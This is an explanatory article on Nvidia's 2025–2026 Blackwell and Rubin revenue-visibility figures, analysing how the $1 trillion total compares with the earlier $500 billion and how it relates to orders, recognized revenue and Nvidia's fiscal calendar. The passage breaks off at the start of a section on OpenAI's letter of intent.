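# Nvidia's revision from $500 billion to $1 trillion in Blackwell and Rubin revenue visibility

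## What Nvidia sells and how it counts its years

In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, said the company could see $500 billion of business for its Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2026. In March 2026 he put the figure at $1 trillion or more, this time through 2027.

Nvidia started in California in 1993 with graphics chips for personal computers. It now earns more than nine-tenths of its revenue from equipment for AI data centers. Kerravala (2026) recounts in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company announced Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026 and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is interim chief executive.

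### From the chip to the rack

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of simple calculations at once, while a central processor (CPU) works through a few streams of varied instructions very fast. This made GPUs good at computing the colors of the pixels on a screen. It also suits them to neural networks, because training a network and running it afterwards to get answers (inference) both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split into many simple calculations. An AI GPU is a chip for this job, with a lot of fast memory packed next to the processor. Each Rubin chip carries 288 gigabytes of this memory, according to the transcript of Huang's keynote of 16 March 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

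The largest models are too big for one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, needs 500 gigabytes just to store them, even in the compact four-bit format that Nvidia promotes. It needs more memory for the text it is processing. Operators therefore spread a large model over many GPUs, which must constantly exchange intermediate results, so the wiring between them matters about as much as the chips.

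Nvidia's first computer for deep learning, the DGX-1 of April 2016, held eight GPUs, and the standard Hopper system still joined eight over NVLink, the company's own high-speed connection. With Blackwell, Nvidia moved to a system that fills a cabinet, or rack, with 72 GPUs, Nvidia's Grace CPUs and the switches that connect them. The Rubin version also has 72 GPUs, but it uses Vera CPUs and doubles the total NVLink bandwidth from 130 to 260 terabytes per second. Nvidia also sells accompanying racks for CPUs, storage, networking and a separate inference chip that came out of its deal with the startup Groq. Huang said in the keynote that "when I would say Hopper, I would hold up a chip", whereas Vera Rubin means the entire system.

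Huang argues for selling whole racks because electricity is limited. A data center with a one-gigawatt connection will never have two, he says, so its owner wants as much output as possible from each watt. He claimed that the Blackwell rack delivers 35 times as much per watt as Hopper. That is Nvidia's own figure for its own product, although Huang added that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis had put the gain at 50 times. Selling racks also brings Nvidia more money per GPU, because the customer buys its CPUs and switches too.

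Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia disclosed neither the number of Vera Rubin systems it had shipped nor an average price. Outsiders therefore can't convert a figure such as $1 trillion into a number of chips or racks without a good deal of guesswork.

### The generations in order

Nvidia names its chip generations after scientists and now aims for a new architecture every year. The "Ultra" versions are upgrades within a generation.

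| Generation | First shipments | GPUs that NVLink joins in the main system |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2022 | 8 |
| Blackwell | late 2024 | 72 |
| Blackwell Ultra | mid-2025 | 72 |
| Rubin | quarter to 25 October 2026 | 72 |
| Rubin Ultra | due 2027 | 72 or 144, depending on the rack |
| Feynman | due 2028 | – |

The generations overlap in the sales figures. In its quarterly report for the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) wrote that Blackwell still made up the majority of its system shipments, that Blackwell Ultra was driving the growth, and that it would keep shipping Blackwell alongside Rubin. Nvidia also held American licenses to sell small amounts of the H200, a Hopper chip, to certain customers in China, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases, and Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of Data Center revenue that quarter.

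"Production" can refer to different stages in this business. At the March 2026 keynote, Huang described the Vera Rubin rack as in full production when customers were receiving early samples and Microsoft had its first rack running. Production shipments, which bring in revenue on a larger scale, began in the quarter that ended in October 2026 and then grew quickly. Vera Rubin sales in that first quarter were $20 billion, a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Kerravala reports that the hyperscalers (the handful of very large cloud and internet companies) needed about a month to bring them into service, half the time Blackwell had taken.

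The date for Rubin Ultra is less certain than the table suggests. Nvidia designed a new rack for it, Kyber, which holds 144 GPUs in one NVLink group. In July 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reported rumors that Kyber had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, and Huang did not address the rumor. On the November call, the company still scheduled Rubin Ultra for 2027. A Kyber delay would not necessarily delay the chip, because the March roadmap also put Rubin Ultra in the existing 72-GPU rack design, with optical links to join several racks into a group of 576 GPUs. But it could delay purchases by some customers who want the larger rack, and any sale that moves from 2027 into 2028 falls outside the period the $1 trillion figure covers. Feynman, due in 2028, is also outside that period.

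### The reporting categories

Nvidia breaks down its revenue by market and doesn't report Blackwell or Rubin revenue separately. The company changed this breakdown in the spring of 2026.

Through January 2026, Nvidia divided its revenue into five categories, which Our World in Data (2026) lists as Data Center, Gaming, Professional Visualization, Auto, and OEM & Other (OEMs are manufacturers that build Nvidia's parts into their own products). Within Data Center, Nvidia gave separate figures for compute (processors and the systems around them) and networking. In its May 2026 results, for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia (2026) replaced this breakdown with two "market platforms". It kept Data Center and added Edge Computing, which covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile networks.

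The change in reporting categories did not alter the Data Center total. Our World in Data compared the eight quarters available in both versions and found that Edge Computing equals the sum of the old non-data-center categories, so a Data Center revenue series can continue through 2026 without adjustment.

What changed is the split inside it. Data Center now divides by type of customer instead of by product:

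- Hyperscale covers the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies.
- ACIE, short for AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise, covers everyone else, including specialized AI clouds such as CoreWeave and data centers that governments pay for.

The May release broke down the quarter's $75.2 billion in Data Center revenue both ways. The old split showed $60.4 billion from compute and $14.8 billion from networking, while the new one divided the total almost equally between Hyperscale and ACIE. The old split had been useful for following the move from chips to racks, since networking revenue had tripled in a year while compute grew 77%.

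In the following quarter, Nvidia moved one company, which it did not name, from ACIE to Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and it restated the earlier quarters to match. This cut ACIE revenue for the quarter to April 2026 from the $37.4 billion first published to $32.2 billion. That one customer therefore accounted for about $5.2 billion in three months, and moving it raised Hyperscale from 50% of Data Center revenue to 57%. Comparisons of customer shares across 2026 are reliable only if the figures all use the same classification.

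Nvidia's total revenue was $115.8 billion in the most recent quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026. Data Center brought in $107.6 billion, which secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits into $60.1 billion for Hyperscale and $47.5 billion for ACIE. Edge Computing brought in the remaining $8.2 billion.

Nvidia's filings also use two accounting segments, Compute & Networking and Graphics. These resemble the market platforms but do not match them, and "compute" has a different meaning in each breakdown. Automotive products, for example, belong to the Compute & Networking segment but to the Edge Computing market platform. In the quarter to July 2026, Compute & Networking revenue was $88.3 billion and Data Center revenue was $89.0 billion.

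### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 falls mostly in calendar 2026.

| Nvidia's year | First and last day | Weeks | Closest calendar year | Days it runs past the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 52 | 2025 | 25 |
| Fiscal 2027 | 26 January 2026 to 31 January 2027 | 53 | 2026 | 31 |
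| Fiscal 2028 | 1 February 2027 to 30 January 2028 | 52 | 2027 | 30 |

Each fiscal year starts and ends about four weeks later than the calendar year it mostly covers (between three and a half and four and a half, depending on where the Sundays fall). Nvidia's sales are large enough for this gap to matter. The company's forecast for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 is $130 billion, give or take 3%, over 14 weeks, or about $9.3 billion a week. If sales arrive evenly, January 2027 will bring in about $41 billion. Someone who checks a promise about "2026" against the results for fiscal 2027 therefore includes January 2027 and leaves out most of January 2026, when weekly sales were far smaller.

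The quarter forecast at $130 billion has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Fiscal 2027 gets an extra week because the last Sunday of January 2027 falls on the 31st, the latest possible date. The forecast is 12% above the previous quarter's $115.8 billion, but only about 4% higher per week. Fiscal 2028 results will be compared with a year that was a week longer.

News reports add to the confusion by dropping the word "fiscal" or by using the calendar year. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* covers the quarter that Nvidia calls the third of fiscal 2027. Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended in October 2025, with revenue of $57.0 billion, about half as much.

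### Who buys the chips

In the March 2026 keynote, Huang said that the top five hyperscalers made up 60% of Nvidia's business. The other 40% went to regional clouds, government-backed "sovereign" clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, supercomputing centers, and makers of robots and other devices. Huang was describing the business in general, a few minutes after giving the $1 trillion figure, and he did not say that the trillion would divide in the same proportions.

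The 60% figure fits reasonably well with the accounts, although their Hyperscale category is not limited to five companies. On the restated numbers, Hyperscale supplied 57% of total revenue and 64% of Data Center revenue in fiscal 2026. By the quarter to October 2026, its share had slipped to 52% of the total and 56% of Data Center, because ACIE revenue had grown faster, roughly tripling in a year.

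The split records who bought the equipment, and the company that will use it may be in the other group. The 60% is therefore not a measure of the five companies' own demand for AI. Huang said that they use part of the equipment themselves, for things like search and recommendations, and rent out the rest. In its report for the July quarter, Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company", again unnamed, contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. The same report also lists hyperscalers among the sources of ACIE's growth, because they had been renting capacity from the smaller AI clouds.

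The company that pays Nvidia is often a server manufacturer, a distributor or a system integrator that assembles the racks and passes them on. Nvidia calls these companies direct customers, along with the clouds and AI developers that order from it themselves. It calls those who buy through direct customers indirect customers, and has to estimate sales to them from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. In the first half of fiscal 2027, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of total revenue. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, where much of the world's server manufacturing is based, accounted for $27.0 billion in the July quarter, more than a quarter of the total.

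## What Huang said in October 2025 and March 2026

### Washington, October 2025

Huang first gave the $500 billion figure on 28 October 2025, in a keynote at the Washington edition of GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. He had just shown a chart of capital spending by six large cloud companies. In the transcript accompanying *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), he says Nvidia has visibility through 2026 into "half a trillion dollars of cumulative Blackwell and early ramps of Rubin", and adds, "This is how much business is on the books." Visibility is Nvidia's word for future sales it considers highly likely.

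The slide gave the same total in chips. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) describes it as showing that Nvidia expected to have sold 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026 and had already shipped 6 million. Huang compared this with Hopper, which sold 4 million GPUs over its life, for about $100 billion. He called the result "five times the growth rate of Hopper", but he was comparing totals (20 million GPUs with 4 million, and $500 billion with $100 billion). He also said he was leaving out China.

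Huang then confused the period the figure covered. He said Nvidia had shipped the 6 million in "the first four quarters of production, three and a half quarters of production". With one quarter left in 2025 and four more in 2026, he said, "the next five quarters" would bring in half a trillion dollars. This is a much bigger claim than the one he had made a minute earlier. It would require Nvidia to sell $100 billion a quarter, about twice its quarterly data center revenue at the time. If the $500 billion was instead cumulative, Nvidia had already booked some of it, and the rest came to roughly $70 billion a quarter. The word "cumulative" and the slide, which includes the 6 million in the 20 million, both support the smaller claim.

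### Kress sets the dates

Three weeks later, on the call of 19 November, Kress, the chief financial officer, clarified that the half trillion dollars ran "from the start of this year through the end of calendar year 2026" (Nvidia, *Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). It was therefore a two-year total, and most of the first year was already over.

Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Kress to confirm the arithmetic. He recalled that Nvidia had put shipments so far at $150 billion, which would leave $350 billion for the next 14 months or so, and he asked whether the total could rise. Kress replied, "Yes, that's correct," and said Nvidia was on track for the $500 billion, though it isn't entirely clear whether her "yes" also covered the $150 billion. She then said, "The number will grow," and cited two deals that could add to the $500 billion: a Saudi agreement for 400,000 to 600,000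 GPUs over three years and a new agreement with the AI developer Anthropic.

The figure was easy to misread even with the dates stated. Fortune (2025) quoted Kress's sentence in full but introduced it as Nvidia's "forecast for the next 14 months". The figure covered 24 months, ten of which had already passed, and Nvidia had already made well over $100 billion of the sales.

On February 25, 2026, Kress told investors in Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that she expected revenue to grow in each quarter of calendar 2026, "exceeding what was included in the $500 billion", but she did not say by how much. She also said that Nvidia had inventory and supply commitments for shipments into calendar 2027.

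Before Huang spoke in March, investors already knew that the $500 billion total was probably too low for the two years it covered, and that Nvidia was preparing for a third year. Part of the second $500 billion therefore belongs to 2026, not 2027.

### San Jose, March 2026

Huang gave the new figure on 16 March 2026, about 50 minutes into his keynote at the main GTC conference in San Jose. He first recalled the earlier $500 billion, now describing it as "very high confidence demand and purchase orders" for Blackwell and Rubin through 2026. Then, according to Nvidia's transcript, he said, "I see through 2027. At least $1 trillion." He added that "in fact, we are going to be short," because he was certain that demand for computing would be much higher.

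He returned to the number several times the next day. In a morning interview, he spoke of "$1 trillion dollar plus of Blackwell and Rubin, not anything else", and said Nvidia had 21 months of new orders still to come before the end of 2027 (CNBC, 2026, transcript). At a press conference, he said the opportunity was "likely to be larger than $1 trillion", according to Nellis and Cherney's (2026) Reuters report, *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion*.

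Analysts also pressed Huang on the $1 trillion figure. Nvidia had scheduled a question session for investors and financial analysts on March 17, and Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) collects his answers from that week's analyst meetings. He said the figure was "not 94 digits of accuracy", but that Nvidia had strong visibility of at least that much. He explained that he had limited it to Blackwell and Rubin so that people could compare it with the figure from the year before, when Nvidia did not yet sell several of its newer products.

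None of these remarks on stage, in the interview or at the press conference included a starting date. "Through 2027" and "by the end of 2027" give only the end of the period, so a listener could easily have taken the $1 trillion to mean future sales. Huang's slide did give a starting point of 2025. Jim Cramer, who interviewed him for CNBC, had noticed this and described the total as covering "2025, 2027". He also said people had got "a little trapped" by the move from $500 billion to $1 trillion.

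On 20 May, Kress stated the full period that the $1 trillion covers. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), she expressed "full confidence in the $1 trillion" of Blackwell and Rubin revenue that the company foresaw "from 2025 through calendar 2027". Nvidia kept the figure unchanged, although two more months of orders had come in. Her wording was slightly more cautious than Huang's, since she dropped the "at least". Huang still talked on that call about what would come on top of the $1 trillion, and he named a growing share of the leading AI developers' business as the largest source.

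### The wrong date for the $500 billion

In the March keynote, Huang introduced the old figure with the words "Last year at this time, I said". But he had said it in Washington on 28 October, only four and a half months earlier. A few sentences later he gave the right occasion as well, placing himself "a few short months" after the Washington event and one year after the previous San Jose conference. (The transcript has "GT, CDC" where he presumably said "GTC DC".)

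Huang repeated the mistake on CNBC the next morning, dating the $500 billion to "about this point" of the previous year. *2026 Highlights* (2026), Nvidia's own summary of the conference, has the same error in "One year ago, we saw roughly $500 billion of demand". *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show* (Oreskovic, 2026), published in Fortune, also said that Huang had given the figure "last year at the conference".

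Other outlets dated the $500 billion forecast differently. Reuters' *Nvidia bets on AI inference as chip revenue opportunity hits $1 trillion* (2026) traced it to the February earnings call, where Kress mentioned it as something Nvidia had shared the year before. Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (16 March 2026) called the $1 trillion double what Nvidia had predicted "in November" and what Huang had projected in Washington. These are the same prediction, which Huang made in October and Kress restated in November.

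Huang's wrong date makes it seem that Nvidia took a year to raise its total by $500 billion, when it took 139 days. A chief executive making a sales pitch would have little reason to understate the speed of that increase, which suggests that the mistake was innocent. The wrong date also hides how much of the old total had already shipped when he announced it. In March 2025, nearly all of a 2025–2026 total would still have been to come, but by late October a quarter or more of it had shipped.

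### Did the figure double?

Huang's total for Blackwell and Rubin revenue doubled from $500 billion in October 2025 to $1 trillion in March 2026. Nvidia's expected sales per year rose by much less, because the first total covers two years and the second covers three.

Oreskovic noticed on the keynote slide that both projections started in 2025, and wrote in Fortune that the update was "not the doubling of demand it may sound like". Oreskovic explained that Huang was adding $500 billion to the earlier figure, not announcing $1 trillion of new demand. The $1 trillion includes the earlier $500 billion, so adding the two would count 2025 and 2026 twice. It also includes many sales Nvidia had already made by the day of the keynote.

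The simplest way to correct for the longer period is to divide each total by its number of years. This gives an average of $250 billion a year for the October figure and about $333 billion for the March one, an increase of a third. Extending the October average by a year would have given $750 billion, so by this measure half of the added $500 billion comes from the extra year and half from a faster pace.

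But an even average poorly describes a company whose sales were growing by more than 60% a year. The October figure already assumed that 2026 would be much bigger than 2025. Nvidia's Data Center revenue for fiscal 2026, which nearly matches calendar 2025, was $194 billion. Subtracting that from $500 billion leaves about $306 billion for 2026. If Nvidia had then expected 2027 only to match 2026, it would have announced a three-year total of about $806 billion. By this measure, about $306 billion of the increase comes from adding a year, and the remaining $194 billion or so reflects higher expectations for 2026 or 2027.

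This second split is rough because it uses Data Center revenue, which includes Hopper and other products that the $500 billion leaves out. The October figure therefore left somewhat more than $306 billion for 2026, and the part due to higher expectations was somewhat less than $194 billion. Even so, $306 billion seems a fairer baseline than the flat average, because a company that expects to sell that much in one year would not normally describe a return to $250 billion in the next as holding steady.

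### Sales still to come

A third way to compare the figures is to exclude what Nvidia had already delivered by each date and calculate how much it would have to sell per month from then on. This comes closest to what a supplier or investor would want to know, but it needs more assumptions.

The usual estimate for October starts from the slide. If 6 million of the 20 million GPUs had shipped, Nvidia had already earned 30% of the $500 billion, or $150 billion, and $350 billion remained. Spread over the 14 months to the end of 2026, that is $25 billion a month.

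This estimate has two weaknesses. It assigns the same revenue to every GPU, although the later ones were to include the more expensive Rubin chips. It is also unclear when Nvidia shipped the 6 million. Huang said "four quarters", then "three and a half", while according to CRN's account of the slide, they shipped "so far this year". A four-quarter period ending in October 2025 would have begun in late 2024, before the start date Kress gave. CRN notes that Nvidia made $11 billion from Blackwell in its first three months of sales, which ended in January 2025. If the 6 million include those early chips, some of the $150 billion falls outside the two-year total.

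Judging by Nvidia's accounts, $150 billion was too high. Data Center revenue was $194 billion in fiscal 2026, including $62 billion in the final quarter, so the first three quarters, which ended in late October 2025, brought in about $132 billion. Blackwell sales in those nine months can't have exceeded that and were probably several billion lower, since Hopper alone still earned about $2 billion in the third quarter. Taking $132 billion as the amount delivered and subtracting it from $500 billion leaves $368 billion, or a little over $26 billion a month, so the original $25 billion remains a decent estimate.

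For March, no one gave a count of GPUs shipped, so the calculation has to rest on revenue:

1. Data Center revenue from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026 was $194 billion.
2. The next quarter, which ran to late April 2026, brought in another $75 billion. Seven of its 13 weeks had passed by the keynote, and at an even pace they account for about $40 billion.
3. Nvidia had therefore booked about $234 billion of the trillion, which leaves $766 billion.
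4. Over the 21 months that Huang mentioned, $766 billion comes to about $36.5 billion a month.

Like the October estimate, this treats all Data Center revenue as Blackwell and Rubin revenue. It also leaves out the first 26 days of January 2025 and takes the trillion as an exact figure, when Huang had called it a minimum. None of these choices changes the answer very much. Every $21 billion added to or removed from the sales already made moves the result by $1 billion a month. Even subtracting the whole company's revenue, gaming chips and all, would only lower it to about $35 billion. (Fiscal 2026 revenue from all products was $215.9 billion, according to Nvidia (2026).)

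| | October 2025 | March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025–2026 | 2025–2027 | one year |
| Total | $500 billion | at least $1 trillion | 100% |
| Average per year | $250 billion | $333 billion | 33% |
| Still to deliver | $350–368 billion | about $766 billion | 108–119% |
| Months left | 14 | 21 | 50% |
| Still to deliver, per month | $25–26 billion | about $36.5 billion | 39–46% |

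The amount still to deliver more than doubled, so "doubled" is an understatement by that measure. The monthly pace, which accounts for the extra time, rose by roughly two-fifths. That is a large upward revision for four and a half months, though a good part of it was needed to keep up with sales that were already growing quickly.

In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's Data Center revenue averaged about $17 billion a month, and the remaining sales needed to reach $500 billion had to average roughly 50% more than that. In the quarter that included the March 2026 keynote, revenue averaged about $25 billion a month, and the remaining sales needed to reach $1 trillion again had to average nearly 50% more. But Nvidia now had longer to get there. If sales rise steadily, they pass the average about halfway through the period. That halfway point was seven months away in October and ten and a half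 months away in March, so sales had to grow by almost 6% a month to meet the October figure and a little under 4% a month to meet the March one.

### How the shares moved

Investors reacted far more strongly to the $500 billion figure than to the $1 trillion one. On 28 October 2025, Nvidia's shares closed almost 5% higher, adding more than $230 billion to its market value and taking it to $4.89 trillion, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Nvidia's stock market value nears record $5 trillion* (2025). On 16 March 2026, the shares jumped briefly when Huang gave the new forecast, then lost most of the gain and closed up 1.2%, Reuters reported. That was a rise of around $50 billion, as the company was then worth about $4.45 trillion. The shares were slightly down early the next day, when Cramer began the CNBC interview by asking Huang whether anyone should care.

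Other news on both days makes it impossible to isolate the figure's effect on Nvidia's share price. In Washington, Huang also announced seven supercomputers for the US Department of Energy and a $1 billion investment in the telecoms company Nokia. The following day is even harder to interpret. Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion that morning, and Smith (2025), writing in Fortune, attributed the surge to the $500 billion figure. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Soars as Trump Fuels Hopes of China Blackwell Sales* (2025) credited President Trump, who had said he would discuss Blackwell chips with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Both explanations may be right, because Huang's figure excluded China and investors could have treated any sales there as a further gain.

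The October number was also a surprise. Two days after the speech, Otto (2025) reported in *Nvidia GTC in DC Blackwell expectations increase* that analysts' average forecast for fiscal 2027 Data Center revenue was $264.9 billion. Huang's statement implied $25 billion a month, or about $300 billion for calendar 2026, which is nearly the same period, excluding Nvidia's other data center products. By March, Kress had already warned that the $500 billion was too low, so a higher number was expected and only its size was new information.

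Constellation Research reported that Wall Street took the extension through 2027 as a sign of weaker growth than it had hoped for, which fits the slower monthly growth that the March figure implied. Some analysts were more positive in comments that Nvidia chose to reprint in its conference summary. One described the outlook for 2027 as "well above the Street", meaning above the average forecast, and another called the trillion "explicitly a floor". The second analyst had a point, because calculating a growth rate from $1 trillion treats it as everything Nvidia would sell from the two generations by the end of 2027, and Huang had told CNBC that 21 months of new orders were still to come.

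## Orders, visibility and recognized revenue

The 21 months of new orders that Huang mentioned would count toward an order total as soon as customers placed them, but toward a revenue total only if Nvidia also delivered the goods by the end of 2027. News organizations disagreed about which kind of total he had given. On the day of the March keynote, Semafor's *Nvidia expects $1 trillion in chip orders through 2027* (2026) reported $1 trillion in orders, up from an earlier projection of $500 billion in revenue. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported at least $1 trillion in revenue, after $500 billion in orders. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Downplays AI Bubble Fears as He Enlists New Partners* (2025) had described the October figure as revenue, while Reuters called it bookings, which usually means orders received.

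If a cloud company orders $10 billion of Rubin racks in October 2027 and Nvidia delivers them in March 2028, the $10 billion counts toward orders through 2027 but not toward revenue through 2027. Nvidia now sells more than $100 billion of goods a quarter, so a typical gap of three months between order and delivery would make the order total more than $100 billion larger than the revenue total.

### From a forecast to a sale

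A large purchase usually becomes firm in stages. The table gives the usual terms, roughly from the least firm to the most.

| Term | Meaning | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customer forecast | A customer tells Nvidia how much it expects to need | The customer can change its mind at no cost |
| Letter of intent | Two companies write down a deal they plan to negotiate | They may never sign the final contract |
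| Purchase order | A customer formally asks to buy stated goods | The terms may let the customer cancel or reschedule |
| Backlog | The total of orders received and not yet delivered | The total is only as firm as the orders in it |
| Remaining performance obligations | Contracted sales not yet delivered, as US accounting rules define them | The customer may default, or the seller may fail to deliver |
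| Shipment | The goods leave the seller | Control may not pass to the customer until they arrive |
| Recognized revenue | The seller enters the sale in its accounts once control has passed | The customer may not have paid yet |

Backlog and remaining performance obligations are totals, not stages that a purchase passes through between forecast, order and shipment. Each company decides what to include in its backlog, but accounting rules limit remaining performance obligations to enforceable contracts. This excludes orders that the customer can cancel without penalty before delivery, and framework agreements that set terms for future orders without committing the customer to a minimum quantity. The rules also let a company leave out contracts that it expects to complete within a year.

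Nvidia can recognize revenue months before customers pay. In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July 2026, it wrote that payment is generally due shortly after delivery, but that some customers with investment-grade credit get between 90 days and a year. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion at the end of that quarter, up from $38.5 billion six months earlier. The balance equaled about 60 days of sales, and Kress attributed the increase to longer payment terms on some large purchases.

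Nvidia's direct customer is often a server manufacturer, so Nvidia can record a sale before the rack reaches a data center.

### What Nvidia discloses about its orders

The notes to Nvidia's quarterly accounts give no backlog figure. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 describes how Nvidia sells and manufactures its products but doesn't give a total for open orders. In August 2026, Kress mentioned the cloud industry's backlog of more than $2 trillion, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Cloud companies expect that money from their own customers, and it will pay for staff, buildings and electricity as well as chips.

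Nvidia discloses some remaining performance obligations, which came to $3.2 billion on 26 July 2026, less than 4% of its revenue for the quarter that had just ended. It had already billed or received $3.0 billion of this, which it records as deferred revenue because it has yet to deliver the goods or services. It had yet to bill the other $244 million.

These figures cover only contracts longer than a year, so they don't measure Nvidia's order book. A $50 billion order for delivery within six months would not appear in them. But any contract that Nvidia had signed by 26 July 2026 for delivery after 26 July 2027 must have been longer than a year, so its unbilled value should be included in the $244 million. The $1 trillion figure also covers sales in the five months after that later date, for which Nvidia therefore had almost no contracts of the kind that accounting rules recognize. It may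 have had orders that customers could still cancel, framework agreements or contracts that left the price open, and it certainly had forecasts.

This is less alarming than it may sound, because chip buyers don't usually sign binding contracts a year and a half ahead, and Nvidia's customers would have had most of another year to place firm orders. But it does mean that the $1 trillion is not a total of signed contracts.

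Customers' advance payments are another sign of firm demand. edgar.tools' *Revenue Recognition*, a guide to company accounts, treats rising deferred revenue as a signal of strong future sales. Nvidia's deferred revenue rose from $2.6 billion to $6.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, mostly because customer advances grew from $160 million to $2.8 billion. However, $6.4 billion is only about six days of sales at the second quarter's pace.

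In the quarterly report, Nvidia also says that its agreements with suppliers may be "cancelable, rescheduled, or adjustable" before it places firm orders. That statement does not cover whether Nvidia's customers can cancel. Nvidia warns that customers may postpone buying a new generation of chips because they lack data center space or capital, and that its estimates of demand "can be inaccurate".

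Nvidia has already lost money by making commitments to suppliers for expected Chinese demand that then disappeared. In April 2025, the US government began to require a license for exports of the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia sold in China. Demand fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could not use and purchases it had promised its suppliers. The government granted some licenses in August, but Kress said on Nvidia's November call that "sizable purchase orders never materialized". H20 sales that quarter were about $50 million. This did not reduce the $500 billion total, because Huang had left China out of it.

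### What Huang's phrase covers

In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the March keynote, Huang describes the earlier $500 billion as "very high confidence demand and purchase orders". That description covers two rows of the table. Purchase orders are formal requests to buy. Demand without a purchase order can only be a forecast, or perhaps a letter of intent, and "very high confidence" is Nvidia's judgment of how likely that demand is to turn into orders.

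Huang did not say how much of the total was orders and how much was forecasts. His description would fit $450 billion of orders and $50 billion of forecasts, or the reverse. Two sentences later he called $500 billion "an enormous amount of revenue", and a few minutes after that he talked about customers "putting down" the trillion dollars, which describes it as their investment. In October he had said the business was "on the books", which sounds more like signed orders than anything he said in March.

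The totals also include goods that Nvidia had already delivered. Based on its Data Center revenue, these made up roughly $234 billion of the trillion by the March keynote. The trillion therefore combined recognized revenue, open purchase orders and forecasts, and only the size of the recognized revenue is known.

In March Huang already expected demand to exceed supply, so the $1 trillion was evidently not just the sum of what customers had asked for. In August Kress said customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in the next fiscal year, but the company expected growth of about 70% because it could not get enough supply. When supply is short, a cancelled order need not reduce revenue, since another customer may take the same racks. But a shortage also gives customers a reason to overstate their needs in the hope of a larger allocation. A large excess of forecasts over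 supply is therefore reassuring, but probably somewhat less than its size suggests.

### How visibility differs from guidance

Guidance is a company's forecast of its own results for a stated period. In August 2026, for example, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter ending in October. The forecast covered everything the company sells, and investors could check it against the reported revenue three months later.

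Nvidia gave no range for either its $500 billion or its $1 trillion visibility figure, and both leave out part of what it sells. The figures also cover two or three years, so a shortfall might not become obvious until near the end of that period. Even then, outsiders can check them only roughly, since Nvidia doesn't report Blackwell and Rubin revenue separately.

Huang evidently did not regard his multi-year visibility totals as guidance. When Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked in August why Nvidia was now willing to forecast a full year, Huang replied that "we've never forecasted or never guided to a year in advance", although he had already announced two such totals on stage. But on the same call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein called the $1 trillion figure Nvidia's "prior outlook" over three years and compared the new forecast with it. Huang answered without objecting to the description.

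The two kinds of figure can also go through different checks inside the company. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the duties of the board's audit committee, which oversees financial reporting, including reviewing earnings releases and the substance of the outlook that executives give on earnings calls. The list doesn't mention conference speeches. Kress later repeated both totals on earnings calls, which brought them within the committee's stated duties, and her versions were more exact than Huang's.

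Both guidance and visibility contain forward-looking statements. The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" for such statements in lawsuits by investors. A company can generally avoid liability for a forecast that turns out wrong if it identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could change the result, or if the investors fail to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. For a spoken forecast, the speaker can refer listeners to a written document that contains the detailed warnings. This is why Nvidia's earnings calls open with a reminder that actual results may differ materially and a reference to its filings. The company adds that it has no obligation to update its statements unless the law requires it.

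The safe harbor does not stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, from bringing its own case, and it does not protect false statements about the present or the past. "We expect $1 trillion in revenue by the end of 2027" is a forecast, while "We hold $1 trillion in purchase orders" is a claim about the present. Huang's "on the books" came closer to a claim about the present than Kress's "visibility" did.

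Nvidia has been in one such dispute since 2018, when investors sued over what its executives had said about stocks of unsold chips and how much cryptocurrency mining was driving demand for GPUs. A district court dismissed the case in 2021, and an appeals court partly revived it two years later. On 25 March 2026, nine days after Huang's keynote, the district court allowed the investors to proceed as a class. Nvidia considers a loss possible but not probable. The case concerns statements from 2017 and 2018 and is unrelated to the $1 trillion figure, but it gives the company a reason to be careful about what it says about demand.

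### OpenAI's letter of intent

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Huang gave the $500 billion figure five weeks later, which raised the question of whether the total included the OpenAI plan.

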